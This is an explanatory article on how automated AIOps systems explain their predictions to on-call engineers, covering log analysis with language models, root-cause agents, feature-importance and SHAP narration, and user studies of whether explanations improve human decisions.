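# Explaining automated predictions to engineers on call

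## What does an automated system tell an engineer on call?

An on-call engineer is the person on duty to respond when a computer service fails. Large services produce more measurements than people can watch, so software monitors most of them. It raises an alert when something looks wrong, and many newer systems also give a likely cause. Researchers call this field AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations.

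An automated system can give an engineer on call a prediction alone (a label, a score or the name of a suspect component), or it can add an explanation. An explanation does not always help, because it takes time to read during an outage and can be wrong even when the prediction is right. The same choice arises for other operators (people who watch and run live systems), such as security analysts and factory inspectors.

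### An on-call shift

For most of a shift, an engineer on call only has to be reachable. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, gives 5 minutes as a typical response time for services that people use directly, and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Responses have to be fast because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months. An engineer who takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop has used up that allowance before starting work on the problem.

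The alert, or page, usually arrives on a phone. The engineer first decides whether it is real and how bad it is, and calls in other teams if needed. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The engineer narrows the problem to one service or configuration file, finds the underlying cause, applies a fix such as a restart or the reversal of a recent change, and checks that the system has recovered. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including the permanent repair and written review afterwards, so it wants no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift.

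All of this work depends on records the service produces. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four kinds. Logs are timestamped lines of text that programs write as they run. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or error rates. Traces follow a request from one component to the next and show where it slowed down or failed. Events are the hosting platform's records of its own actions, such as restarting a program. Anomaly detection means flagging stretches of these records that look abnormal. Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started an incident, as opposed to its symptoms.

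Symptoms often appear far from the fault. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new release of a payment service that stores objects in memory and never clears them. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alert fires for the slowness. Restarting the payment service would help for a while, but only undoing the release would remove the fault. The paper defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted.

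The engineer is also working under stress, which Google warns can affect judgement. If an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and an outside system caused the first three, it is very tempting to blame that system again without checking. The engineer will therefore already half believe an explanation that blames the same system.

### The same log lines with a label and with a reason

In *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) presented LogPrompt, which asks a language model to judge log lines and give its reasons. They illustrated it with lines from BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose logs are a standard test set. *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) reports that the set contains 4,747,963 messages, collected from 131,072 processors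 over seven months, and that 348,460 of the messages are tagged as alerts.

On the afternoon of June 3, 2005, the machine logged "63543 double-hummer alignment exceptions", then 162 more, then 141 more. Shortly after midnight it logged two failures to read a message from a "control stream", each with a network address.

A conventional detector only flags these lines as anomalous, so the engineer knows where to look but nothing else. They still have to read every line in the window, find out what a double hummer is, and decide which messages matter, if any. An engineer who has had many false alarms from this detector that week may well close the alert without investigating.

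LogPrompt's answer was also yes, but it included an explanation that gives the engineer two specific things to check. It said that the large number of double-hummer exceptions and the failed reads "suggest underlying issues with the system".

The first is weak. Martin and Mendell (2006) explain in *Blue Gene Compilers and Optimization* that "double hummer" is a nickname for the processor's paired arithmetic instructions, which work on two numbers at once. An alignment exception occurs when a number sits at an awkward position in memory. According to IBM Developer, PowerPC processors then leave the operating system to handle the access in software, which is much slower. So 63,543 exceptions probably mean that somebody's program was running slowly. The people who labelled the logs seem to have thought so too. In a copy of the data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, messages of this type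 have the severity "INFO" and do not count as alerts, not even one that reports 42,535,450 exceptions. A message similar to the failed-read message, however, has the severity "FATAL" and counts as an alert.

The verdict was probably right, then, but half of the reason given for it was irrelevant. An engineer who knew the machine would skip the exceptions and go straight to the failed reads, so the sentence would save them time. A newcomer might start with the exceptions, since they come first in the sentence and 63,543 is a large number. Neither engineer learns what broke, because "underlying issues with the system" doesn't identify a cause, and the sentence omits the two network addresses, which are the most useful information in the log for finding one.

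In Liu and colleagues' example, LogPrompt also noted that the number 63543 was the count of exceptions. This note does not justify a conclusion, but it saves a reader who does not know these logs from having to consult the manual.

### Explanation, justification and evidence

An explanation is anything presented with a prediction to show why the system made it or why the engineer should believe it, such as a highlighted log line, a chart or a paragraph. A justification is an explanation that gives a written argument for accepting the prediction, such as LogPrompt's sentence. Evidence is the log lines, measurements or query results that the engineer can look up independently. The model writes the justification, but the supercomputer produced its log lines long before any model read them. A log line that appears in a justification becomes evidence once the engineer has found it in the log.

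An explanation is correct if it is true of the system that failed, plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others, as an invented incident shows, although people tend to assume that the three go together.

At 02:10 on a Sunday the checkout of an online shop stops working. The security certificate of the payment service expired at 02:00, and the other services now refuse to connect to it. A model names the payment service as the culprit, which is right. But it never looked at the certificate. In its training data most weekend incidents began in the payment service, and it went by that. Any of these explanations could appear next to its answer:

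| Explanation on the screen | Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Its certificate expired at 02:00, so other services reject it." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The release at 01:40 has used up its memory." | No | Yes | No |
| "Weekend incidents usually start there." | No, it names no fault | No | Yes |

An engineer given the first explanation renews the certificate and goes back to bed, but one given the second undoes a harmless release while the shop stays down. The engineer can't tell from the wording which explanation is right, but can find out by checking the certificate's expiry date.

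The third explanation doesn't help the engineer repair anything, but it is the only one that shows how little the answer is based on. If the fault is in the database next Sunday, this model will still identify the payment service as the cause, perhaps with another fluent explanation. The engineer needs correctness to fix the current incident, but faithfulness matters more for deciding how far to trust the system next time.

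### Precision, recall and false alarms

How much an engineer needs from an explanation depends heavily on how often alerts are false alarms, raised when nothing needs attention. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines two measures of this problem. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alert.

Suppose a service has 30 real problems in a month. Its detector raises 100 alerts, and 25 of them point to real problems. Precision is 25 out of 100, or 25%. Recall is 25 out of 30, or 83%. The engineer receives 75 false alarms and gets no alert for five of the real problems.

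These numbers are close to the precision of 0.249 and recall of 0.834 that Liu and colleagues measured for LogPrompt on the supercomputer logs. That 2023 result came from a much weaker language model than today's, with no training on those logs. Three older detectors, trained on only the first 4,000 lines, had even lower precision, between 0.016 and 0.156.

Simple rules can do even worse. Google describes one that fires whenever at least 0.1% of requests have failed over the past ten minutes. It catches every serious failure, but it could also fire 144 times every day while the service still met its monthly target and nobody needed to act. According to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, when pages come too often, employees second-guess, skim or ignore them, and can miss a real one.

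Suppose that in the example month, an engineer needs ten minutes with the logs to dismiss each of the 75 false alarms, or twelve and a half hours in total. If explanations cut the time to two minutes each, the total falls to two and a half hours. That saving depends on the explanations of false alarms looking different from the explanations of real ones. If the model produces equally convincing explanations for all 100 alerts, the engineer can't use them to tell which 25 are real.

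When a detector is right 95% of the time, engineers have few false alerts to dismiss, so an explanation helps mainly by shortening the search for the cause. In either case, explanations can't help with the five missed problems, because those problems trigger no alert.

### From alert labels to written diagnoses

Zhao and colleagues divide the history of these tools into three generations. The first turned logs and metrics into anomaly scores, forecasts or labels, and left the operator to connect the symptoms, find the cause and choose a response. The second also traced problems along the dependencies between services and tried to separate the original fault from its knock-on effects, which gave the operator better candidates for the cause. Most second-generation methods still ran the same steps for every incident.

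Language models were first used in incident response to write suggestions for engineers. One early system, tested on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, proposed root causes and fixes using only each incident's title and summary. It had no access to the failing service's records, so it could not check its proposals against them.

Third-generation systems investigate problems using an agent, which here means a language model that chooses its next query based on what the last one returned. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical job, in which a service slows down after a routine release. The agent has to retrieve the recent changes, run a few queries to distinguish between the possible causes, and propose a remedy such as switching off the new feature.

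Zhao and colleagues searched the literature through August 2026, audited 22 systems that use language models, and classified each by what its developers had actually tested. Fourteen only advised a human. Six chose their own queries but could not change anything. Two could act on the running service within narrow limits.

The software company Cognition launched a commercial on-call agent in October 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent identified and repaired every fault in SREGym, a benchmark of failures in live systems. At one customer, it is the first to handle most engineering alerts, and it often fixes a medium-severity problem or tests a code change before paging anyone. Engineers there may first learn of an incident from the agent's account of it.

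These accounts are right far more often than they used to be, though not always. Bi and colleagues tested old and new methods on the same 90 incidents. Statistical and causal methods without a language model ranked a true root cause first in 6 to 39% of cases. Mid-priced language models in simple set-ups did so in 65 to 77%, and the best runs with stronger models reached 87%. The score depends only on naming the faulty component, so all three explanations in the invented incident above would have earned full marks.

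The models seem to be weak at identifying causes. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates them as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still prone to mistake correlation for causation.

One diagnosis from Bi and colleagues' tests gives the engineer much more than a yes-or-no label, but leaves some of the investigation to do. A shop's front page was showing errors. The model named the inventory service as the cause because it was refusing connections from the shopping cart, and cited the log entries it relied on. Refused connections had risen from 43 before the incident to 609 during it, while successful stock look-ups had fallen from 3,205 to none. An engineer can confirm both counts with one query. The drop in look-ups is stronger evidence, since some connections were already being refused before the incident. The counts don't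 show why the inventory service was refusing connections. A crash or a wrong port number in a new configuration could produce the same log entries, and the two need different repairs.

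## How are explanations of operational predictions produced?

There are four common ways to explain an operational prediction. Software can probe a trained statistical model to find which inputs drive its output. A language model can give a reason along with its answer. A system can query the failing service, and a language model can then describe the results. Finally, a second model can describe in words what another system did. The method largely determines whether an explanation describes the model, the failed system or neither.

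### Probing a statistical model

A model that predicts disk failures takes in measurements, called features, and returns a probability. If the model is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, an engineer can't tell why it made a prediction by inspecting its internals. Permutation feature importance doesn't require inspecting them. It shuffles one feature's values among the disks in the test data and measures how much worse the predictions become.

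Suppose a disk-failure model has an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen failing disk above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If shuffling the counts of unstable sectors lowers the AUC to 0.70, that feature has an importance of 0.15. If shuffling the temperatures lowers it only to 0.849, the model hardly uses temperature. Repeating this for every feature gives a ranking by importance.

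The ranking describes the model as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the model flagged a particular disk. To explain a single prediction, researchers often fit a simpler model around it. *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2021) applies this method at a French maker of business software. The company's neural network, built from 170,000 incident reports collected over seven years, assigns each new report to one of 30 teams. Its top-ranked team had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.73 for logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people can read directly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

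To explain one of the network's choices, Remil and colleagues generated 250 artificial reports similar to the real one and ran the network on them. They then fitted a linear equation that reproduced the network's answers for reports like these. In their worked example, the equation for a report sent to the technical team is "disk" − 0.5 × "http" + 0.3 × "full". The words "disk" and "full" made the network more likely to choose that team, and "http" made it less likely.

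Explaining 2,000 reports in this way gives 2,000 equations, which is too many to read. The researchers therefore wrote an algorithm that sorts reports into groups, each with a readable rule for membership and one shared equation. It starts with all the reports in a single group and tries splitting them on every feature, such as the hour of the day or the presence of a word. It keeps the split that brings the equations closest to the network's answers, then repeats.

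The top choices from 25 groups matched the network's almost as well as those from 2,000 separate equations, with an F1 of 0.87 compared with 0.88. One rule covers reports whose summary mentions "stock" but not "stats". These most often go to the team for stock software.

Both scores measure agreement with the network, whether or not the network chose the right team. The equations are therefore close to faithful but no more correct than the network, which makes them useful for finding its faults. In one equation, the word "functionality" made the technical team more likely if it appeared in a report's title and less likely if in the summary, which makes little sense as a way to route incidents. The procedure took about three hours, so it suits a review of the model better than an incident in progress.

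### Whether the ranking stays the same

An engineer who acts on a feature ranking needs it to stay consistent when the model retrains. *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models* (Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an engineer whose nightly job keeps failing. A model ranks the launch of another team's job as one of the factors most strongly associated with the failures, so the engineer asks that team to move it. A few days later, before the move takes effect, the model retrains on new data and the other job drops out of the ranking.

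Lyu and colleagues looked for this kind of change in two public data sets. One covers 670,000 jobs on a Google computing cluster over 29 days, and the other has three years of daily disk measurements from the storage company Backblaze. They trained seven types of model to predict failures and ranked the features by permutation importance.

Each model was first retrained ten times on data from the same period. The rankings changed for three reasons: random steps in some learning algorithms, the random search for good settings, and random sampling of the training data. Sampling generally had the largest effect. With all three fixed, every retraining gave exactly the same ranking. That is little reassurance, because repeating the same calculation on the same data has to give the same result. Fixing the random choices hides the variation from the engineer, but the ranking still depends on which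 records were sampled.

Lyu and colleagues compared different models that predicted about equally well. They measured agreement between the models' rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On the Google data, the median was 0.81 among the most accurate models and between 0.47 and 0.53 in the less accurate groups. Agreement became strong, above 0.6, once the AUC passed about 0.75. They therefore advise against interpreting any model with a lower AUC, even one that is easy to read.

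Accuracy may be only part of the reason the models agree. Nearly all of the most accurate models on the Google data were random forests or gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees. Models built so similarly might rank features alike for that reason alone. The disk data are some evidence against this, since other types of model did nearly as well there and agreement was still strong.

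The last test covered changes over time. Models retrained on all past data, or on the most recent half, stayed closer to earlier rankings than two methods that combine many small models, each trained on a short period. On the disk data, one of these two methods agreed strongly with the earlier rankings in only four of 18 months, and the other in only one. But the standard of comparison for each period was itself a ranking from whichever model best predicted the next period.

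None of the three tests compared a ranking with the known cause of a failure. A stable ranking shows which inputs good models rely on, but those inputs may be associated with the failures without causing them. If the other team's job and a backup that overloads the network both always start at 2 a.m., a model can rank the job highly even though moving the job wouldn't prevent the failures.

### Asking a language model for a reason

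A language model can give a reason in the same response as its prediction, with no separate analysis. LogPrompt, the 2023 system that produced the "double-hummer" explanation, worked this way. Liu and colleagues built it on a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, entirely by designing the prompt.

The simplest prompt was an instruction to sort log entries into normal and abnormal, and the model did this poorly. For example, it flagged the string 0x00000000 because it interpreted the zeros as an invalid memory access. It also flagged entries that it interpreted as corrupted.

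Liu and colleagues added a set of explicit rules and a request for a short reason for each verdict. Under the rules, the model had to mark an entry normal if it contained odd values or too little information, and had to ignore the placeholders that stood in for variable parts of the message. It could mark an entry abnormal only if the text itself contained an alert, such as the word "error" or "interrupt".

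They tested the additions one at a time on BGL, the BlueGene/L logs, and on logs from another supercomputer, Spirit. The table gives the F1 scores for individual message types and for sessions, which are blocks of 100 messages. A session counted as abnormal if the model flagged anything in it.

| Prompt | BGL, sessions | BGL, message types | Spirit, sessions | Spirit, message types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
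| Simple | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.445 | 0.086 |
| With reasons | 0.307 | 0.183 | 0.443 | 0.096 |
| With reasons and rules | 0.384 | 0.321 | 0.450 | 0.116 |

Both additions helped a great deal on BGL, but the session scores on Spirit barely changed. The session measure may be part of the reason. With the full prompt, LogPrompt had a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.290 on Spirit, which a detector would also get by flagging almost every session if 29% of them were abnormal. The scores for message types on Spirit rose slightly but stayed low.

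Liu and colleagues conclude that asking a model for reasons improves its answers. They attribute this to the model drawing on sound chains of argument from its training text, which makes its answers more logical.

The format of LogPrompt's answers makes it unlikely that the reason given for a log entry affects the verdict on that entry. LogPrompt sends many entries in one query and tells the model to reply with a numbered list, in which each item gives the verdict and then the reason. A language model generates each word from only the prompt and the words it has already written, so the verdict on entry 1 is fixed before the model writes the reason for it. That reason can affect only the verdicts on later entries.

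The improvement on BGL therefore needs another explanation. The model may apply its early reasons to the rest of the list. For example, after writing that register values are normal, it may treat later register values as normal too. The wording of the request for reasons could also change the verdicts by itself, perhaps by making the model less likely to raise an alarm.

An experiment would help to separate these possibilities if it sent one entry per query and put the reason before the verdict in half of the trials and after it in the other half. If reasoning helps, the trials with the reason first should score higher. If the gain remains when the verdict comes first, the wording must be responsible, since no earlier reasons could influence the verdict. The published ablation, which adds one part of the prompt at a time, includes neither condition.

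The labels used for scoring are also unreliable. For *RationAnomaly* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five industry experts reviewed all 3,046 message types in the two data sets and corrected 225 of the labels, or 7.4%. Nearly all the errors were real failures marked as normal, including "Connection refused" and "segmentation violation". Some of LogPrompt's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. When Xu and colleagues tested LogPrompt with corrected labels, it scored 0.834 on BGL sessions, more than twice its original score, although they also drew their test sessions differently.

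A reason written after the verdict on a log entry is a justification. It can't record how the model reached the verdict, because the verdict came first. It may be correct about the failed system, particularly if it repeats something from the log line, but nothing guarantees that it is, so the engineer has to check.

### Training a model to reason first

Successors to LogPrompt put the reasoning before the answer. *R-Log* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 2,632 worked examples, each with a log, a line of reasoning and a conclusion. The reasoning followed 13 templates that the researchers drew from published rules, operations manuals and interviews with engineers at Huawei. One template for root causes starts with the key problem in the log, then traces it to its direct cause and back to the original fault.

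Imitating examples was not enough, because ordinary training counts every word equally, so a long passage of reasoning outweighs the short conclusion at the end. A model can then learn to write convincing reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. R-Log therefore adds a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks and receives a reward for correct results. On a type of task that neither model had trained on, R-Log scored 228% higher than an earlier model trained only on logs and answers. The two models differ in both their examples and their training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

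Xu and colleagues' RationAnomaly comes closer to isolating it. Their model also writes its reasoning first, and it receives separate rewards for a correct verdict and for good reasoning. Its F1 on Spirit's message types fell from 0.862 to 0.822 without the reward for reasoning, and to 0.798 without any reinforcement learning.

Part of the reward for good reasoning depends on how many words and phrases the reasoning shares with the log. This discourages invention, but a model can still earn that part of the reward by copying the log line and then misinterpreting it. Putting the reasoning before the verdict allows it to shape the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will, since a model can write steps that don't affect its answer.

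### Collecting the data before writing

LogPrompt and its successors use only the log lines they are given, whereas an on-call engineer would look for more data. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes RCACopilot, a system that collects more data and uses a language model to name and explain the cause. Microsoft uses it for an email service that carries about 150 billion messages a day. Teams at Microsoft had already used the data-collection part for over four years, and the language model was a more recent addition.

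Engineers first write a handler for each type of alert. A handler is a decision tree of queries and checks, much like the written troubleshooting guides it replaces. When an alert fires, the matching handler runs and collects the error logs, program states and measurements that the engineers thought relevant. A language model condenses the results to about 120 words. The system then finds the five most similar past incidents, each from a different category of cause. It gives extra weight to recent incidents because most incidents that recur at Microsoft do so within 20 days. Finally, the model chooses the past incident that has the same root cause as the new one, or answers that none does, and explains its choice.

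In one incident, a mail server could not connect to another machine, and the alert reported only the failed connection. The handler's results also included a count of open network sockets, the connection points that programs use to send data. The server had run out of sockets, with 15,276 open and 14,923 of those held by a single program. An engineer who sees those two numbers hardly needs an explanation. The model's summary kept the total and the program's name but replaced 14,923 with "the majority".

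Chen and colleagues tested the system on a quarter of the 653 incidents from one year. Given only the alert, it predicted the category of cause with an F1 of 0.379. The score was 0.689 with the handler's results and 0.766 with a condensed version of them. Adding the alert to the full results lowered the score to 0.525. When every category counted equally, however common, the best score was only 0.533, which means the system did much worse on rare causes.

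The past incidents mattered even more than the data. Without them, the same model scored 0.026, partly because a model without the team's list of causes is unlikely to generate a name like "HubPortExhaustion".

Explanations based on real data were also sometimes wrong. In another incident, processes crashed across many machines because a disk was full. RCACopilot had no earlier case to match, so it generated a new category, "I/O Bottleneck". It cited real input and output errors and inferred from them that the system was struggling to handle the flow of data. Chen and colleagues consider this close to the right answer, but the difference matters to an engineer on call, because a full disk needs space cleared, while a bottleneck suggests reducing the load.

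Handlers also have to exist before the incident, but a quarter of the incidents in the data set had a cause that was new to the team. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), also from Microsoft, replaced the fixed handlers with an agent that writes a short thought before each query and stops after at most 20 rounds.

The agent leaves a trace of what it looked up. This is a useful explanation, but the trace doesn't make the conclusion any deeper. In one of Roy and colleagues' sample traces, the agent retrieves the incident's details, which show that a test failed. It then gives the root cause as a likely failure of a task in that test, which mostly repeats the symptom.

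A more recent agent at Meta keeps the evidence separate from the text the model writes. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that divides an investigation into questions and gives each one to a separate worker agent. The system records every query result with its source, the time range it covers and whether the query worked. Diviner's software doesn't let a failed query count for or against a hypothesis, which prevents the common mistake of treating a search that timed out as if it had found no errors. A search that runs and finds no errors is evidence that there were none, at least in the period searched.

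The agent also relies less on past incidents than RCACopilot does. It can use them to decide what to check, but only current data can support a conclusion. Before the agent reports, another agent checks its claims against the records and turns any unsupported claim into a new question. If time runs out, the engineer receives a partial report that lists what is still unknown.

Diviner found the exact root cause in 45% of the incidents that Ghosh and colleagues could score, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It averaged 80% for groundedness, a measure of how well valid evidence supports its claims and steps. An account can therefore rest on real records and still miss the cause. In incidents involving releases of new machine-learning models, groundedness was 72%, but the agent found the exact cause in only 38%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to missing data, such as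 records linking a particular release to its effects.

The contribution of the separate records is less clear. In a controlled comparison, adding Diviner's software to the language model Claude raised the exact-cause score by 11 percentage points. Groundedness was three points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The version Meta runs scored 11 points higher on groundedness than Claude alone, but the two differ in more than record-keeping.

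An explanation produced this way can be true to the data, and the engineer can trace each claim to a query. The list of queries is also a faithful record of what the agent did, because software keeps it rather than the model writing it from memory. But the engineer still has only the agent's own account of why it preferred one hypothesis to another.

### Using a second model as a narrator

The remaining method uses a language model to turn numbers that describe a statistical model into prose. The numbers usually come from SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features. Suppose a model gives disks an average failure risk of 2%, but gives one disk 30%. SHAP might assign 20 percentage points of the difference to damaged sectors, 10 to age and minus 2 to temperature. The shares always add up to the whole difference, here 28 points. SHAP calculates each share by averaging the feature's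 effect on the prediction over every possible order of adding the features. This rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings.

Few engineers want to read a table of these shares at night. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists several systems that convert them to text, including XAIstories and Explingo. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a framework for energy systems in which the language model receives the type of the predicting model, a ranked list of features and the direction in which each feature pushed the prediction. The language model does not receive the charts that a human analyst would use.

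A language model that puts an explanation into words is not supposed to add its own reasons for the prediction. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, makes this an explicit rule. Its language model only describes the importance scores, because any reasons it added might not be faithful to the model that made the prediction.

A good narrator therefore represents the first model accurately, and its explanation can't be more correct than that model. In the invented incident with the expired certificate, a faithful narrator could report only that the day of the week counted heavily in the prediction. It could not mention the certificate because the model didn't use that information.

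Language models do not always report the numbers accurately. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that a language model may reverse the direction of an effect that seems counterintuitive. In the disk example, temperature lowered the predicted risk, but a language model trained on many texts about heat damaging disks might write that it raised the risk. This false statement would sound more plausible than the true one, and would hide the sort of oddity that Remil and colleagues found with the word "functionality".

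Software can catch mismatches between a generated explanation and the SHAP table it describes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text. The system compares these with the original table and reports any errors, so that the text can be corrected.

Coverage is easier to achieve. *NEURON* (2026), which explains predictions to doctors, produced narratives that mentioned features carrying 94% of the total SHAP weight. The narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect the needs of human readers, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. But a narrative can mention a feature and still get the direction of its effect wrong, so coverage must be combined with a check like the one above.

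That check also has a gap, because it can only compare what is in the table. A narrator might correctly report that age raised the disk's risk by ten points, then add that the motor is probably wearing out. The rank, direction and value would all match the table, but the predicting model has no information about the motor. An engineer might then spend half an hour investigating a fault that only the narrator suggested.

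## Do people decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone?

A false explanation, such as a motor fault that doesn't exist, can waste half an hour of an engineer's time, while an accurate one can save as much. To find out which effect is larger, researchers give two groups of people the same predictions, show the explanations to only one group, and compare the decisions.

Overall accuracy is not enough to show whether an explanation helps people decide better. An explanation can persuade people to accept more of the system's predictions, both correct and wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance. If the system is usually right, accuracy goes up even though people catch fewer of its mistakes.

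### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The experiment closest to operations work took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 factory workers to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs in 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. A model scored each board's quality from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. They all had a picture of a faultless product. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

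In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They had a model's score, with or without a heatmap.

Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless items approved and the share of defective items rejected. Only 28 of the 200 boards were defective, so a worker who approved everything would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

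| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

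The factory workers were more accurate on every measure with the heatmap than with the model's score alone, and they were no slower. The model by itself had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers who saw only its score would have done better, on average, by always following it. With the heatmap, 73.1% of the workers were more accurate than the model.

The figures for wrong predictions are based on very few images. The model's published accuracy implies that it got five of the 200 boards wrong, with two missed defects and three false alarms. On that basis, the overruling rates mean that people accepted a wrong prediction in 4 of 130 decisions with the heatmap and 15 of 110 without it. That difference is statistically significant, but a different five mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

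The radiologists, by contrast, improved only on healthy X-rays. The published rates imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in 32% of these X-rays with the score alone and in 23% with the heatmap. They found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, and that share was far higher than the model's 71.4%.

However, the radiologists also overruled fewer of the model's mistakes when they had the heatmap. The article's main text gives no significance test for this drop, and each radiologist saw only about five wrong predictions, so it could be due to chance. The drop also had little effect on the total. Across 50 X-rays, the heatmap added about four correct decisions where the model was right and removed about a third of a correct decision where it was wrong.

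The workers caught nearly all of the model's mistakes, while the radiologists caught only about half. Senoner and colleagues don't explain why, but the two tasks differed in ways that probably matter. A worker could compare the highlighted patch with the same place in the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist had no picture of the same chest without a lesion, so looking where the heatmap was highlighted might not be enough to tell whether there was one.

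The heatmaps also had different meanings. In the factory they marked where the board itself differed from a faultless one, whereas on the X-rays they marked the areas that most influenced the model's prediction. If the model mistook normal tissue for a lesion, a faithful heatmap would highlight that tissue and could make the mistake look more convincing.

The X-ray model was also wrong more often, on about five images in 50 instead of five in 200, and its mistakes may have been on harder images. We can't separate these causes because the people, images and models all differed between the experiments. A simple test would be to remove the reference picture for half of the factory workers. If the heatmap is useful because of the picture, those workers should gain much less from the heatmap.

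### Written explanations of wrong answers

Most newer operations tools give written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which a model suggested a finding such as pneumonia. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

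The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestions were right 70% of the time. Expert radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. They rated this separately from the suggestion because a wrong suggestion can come with true statements about the X-ray.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, clinicians with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most harmful combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively correct written explanation, which made clinicians 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than with no explanation.

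A mostly correct explanation can still use real observations to support a wrong answer. In the full-disk incident, Microsoft's RCACopilot cited real I/O errors as signs of a bottleneck. An engineer who looked up those errors would find them in the log and might take this as confirmation of the diagnosis. Checking an answer therefore involves checking whether the facts in its explanation support it, as well as whether they are true.

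The written explanations were more useful alongside a heatmap. Kayser and colleagues looked separately at cases where correct suggestions had better explanations and wrong suggestions had worse ones. In these cases, clinicians were 6.3 points more accurate with both a written explanation and a heatmap than with the suggestion alone. Written explanations alone gave no such gain. The heatmap may have helped clinicians compare the text with a particular place on the X-ray.

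Explanations also took time to read. Clinicians spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with a bare suggestion and 42.8 seconds with a written explanation. They still liked the written explanations best. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the study had made the two equally accurate.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 320 members of the public. Participants used a table of facts to decide whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. The language model GPT-4o predicted the answers correctly roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

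People followed the model more often when its predictions came with explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Their accuracy did not measurably change. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

This was a hard test for explanations because people could check very little. If the explanation for predicting that a student will fail is that she studies for only two hours a week, a reader can confirm the two hours in the table but can't find out whether she failed. An engineer on call can usually check more than that.

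Explanations may change how people respond to recommendations even when accuracy stays about the same. In the preliminary results of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, but people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the system explained them with predicted outcomes.

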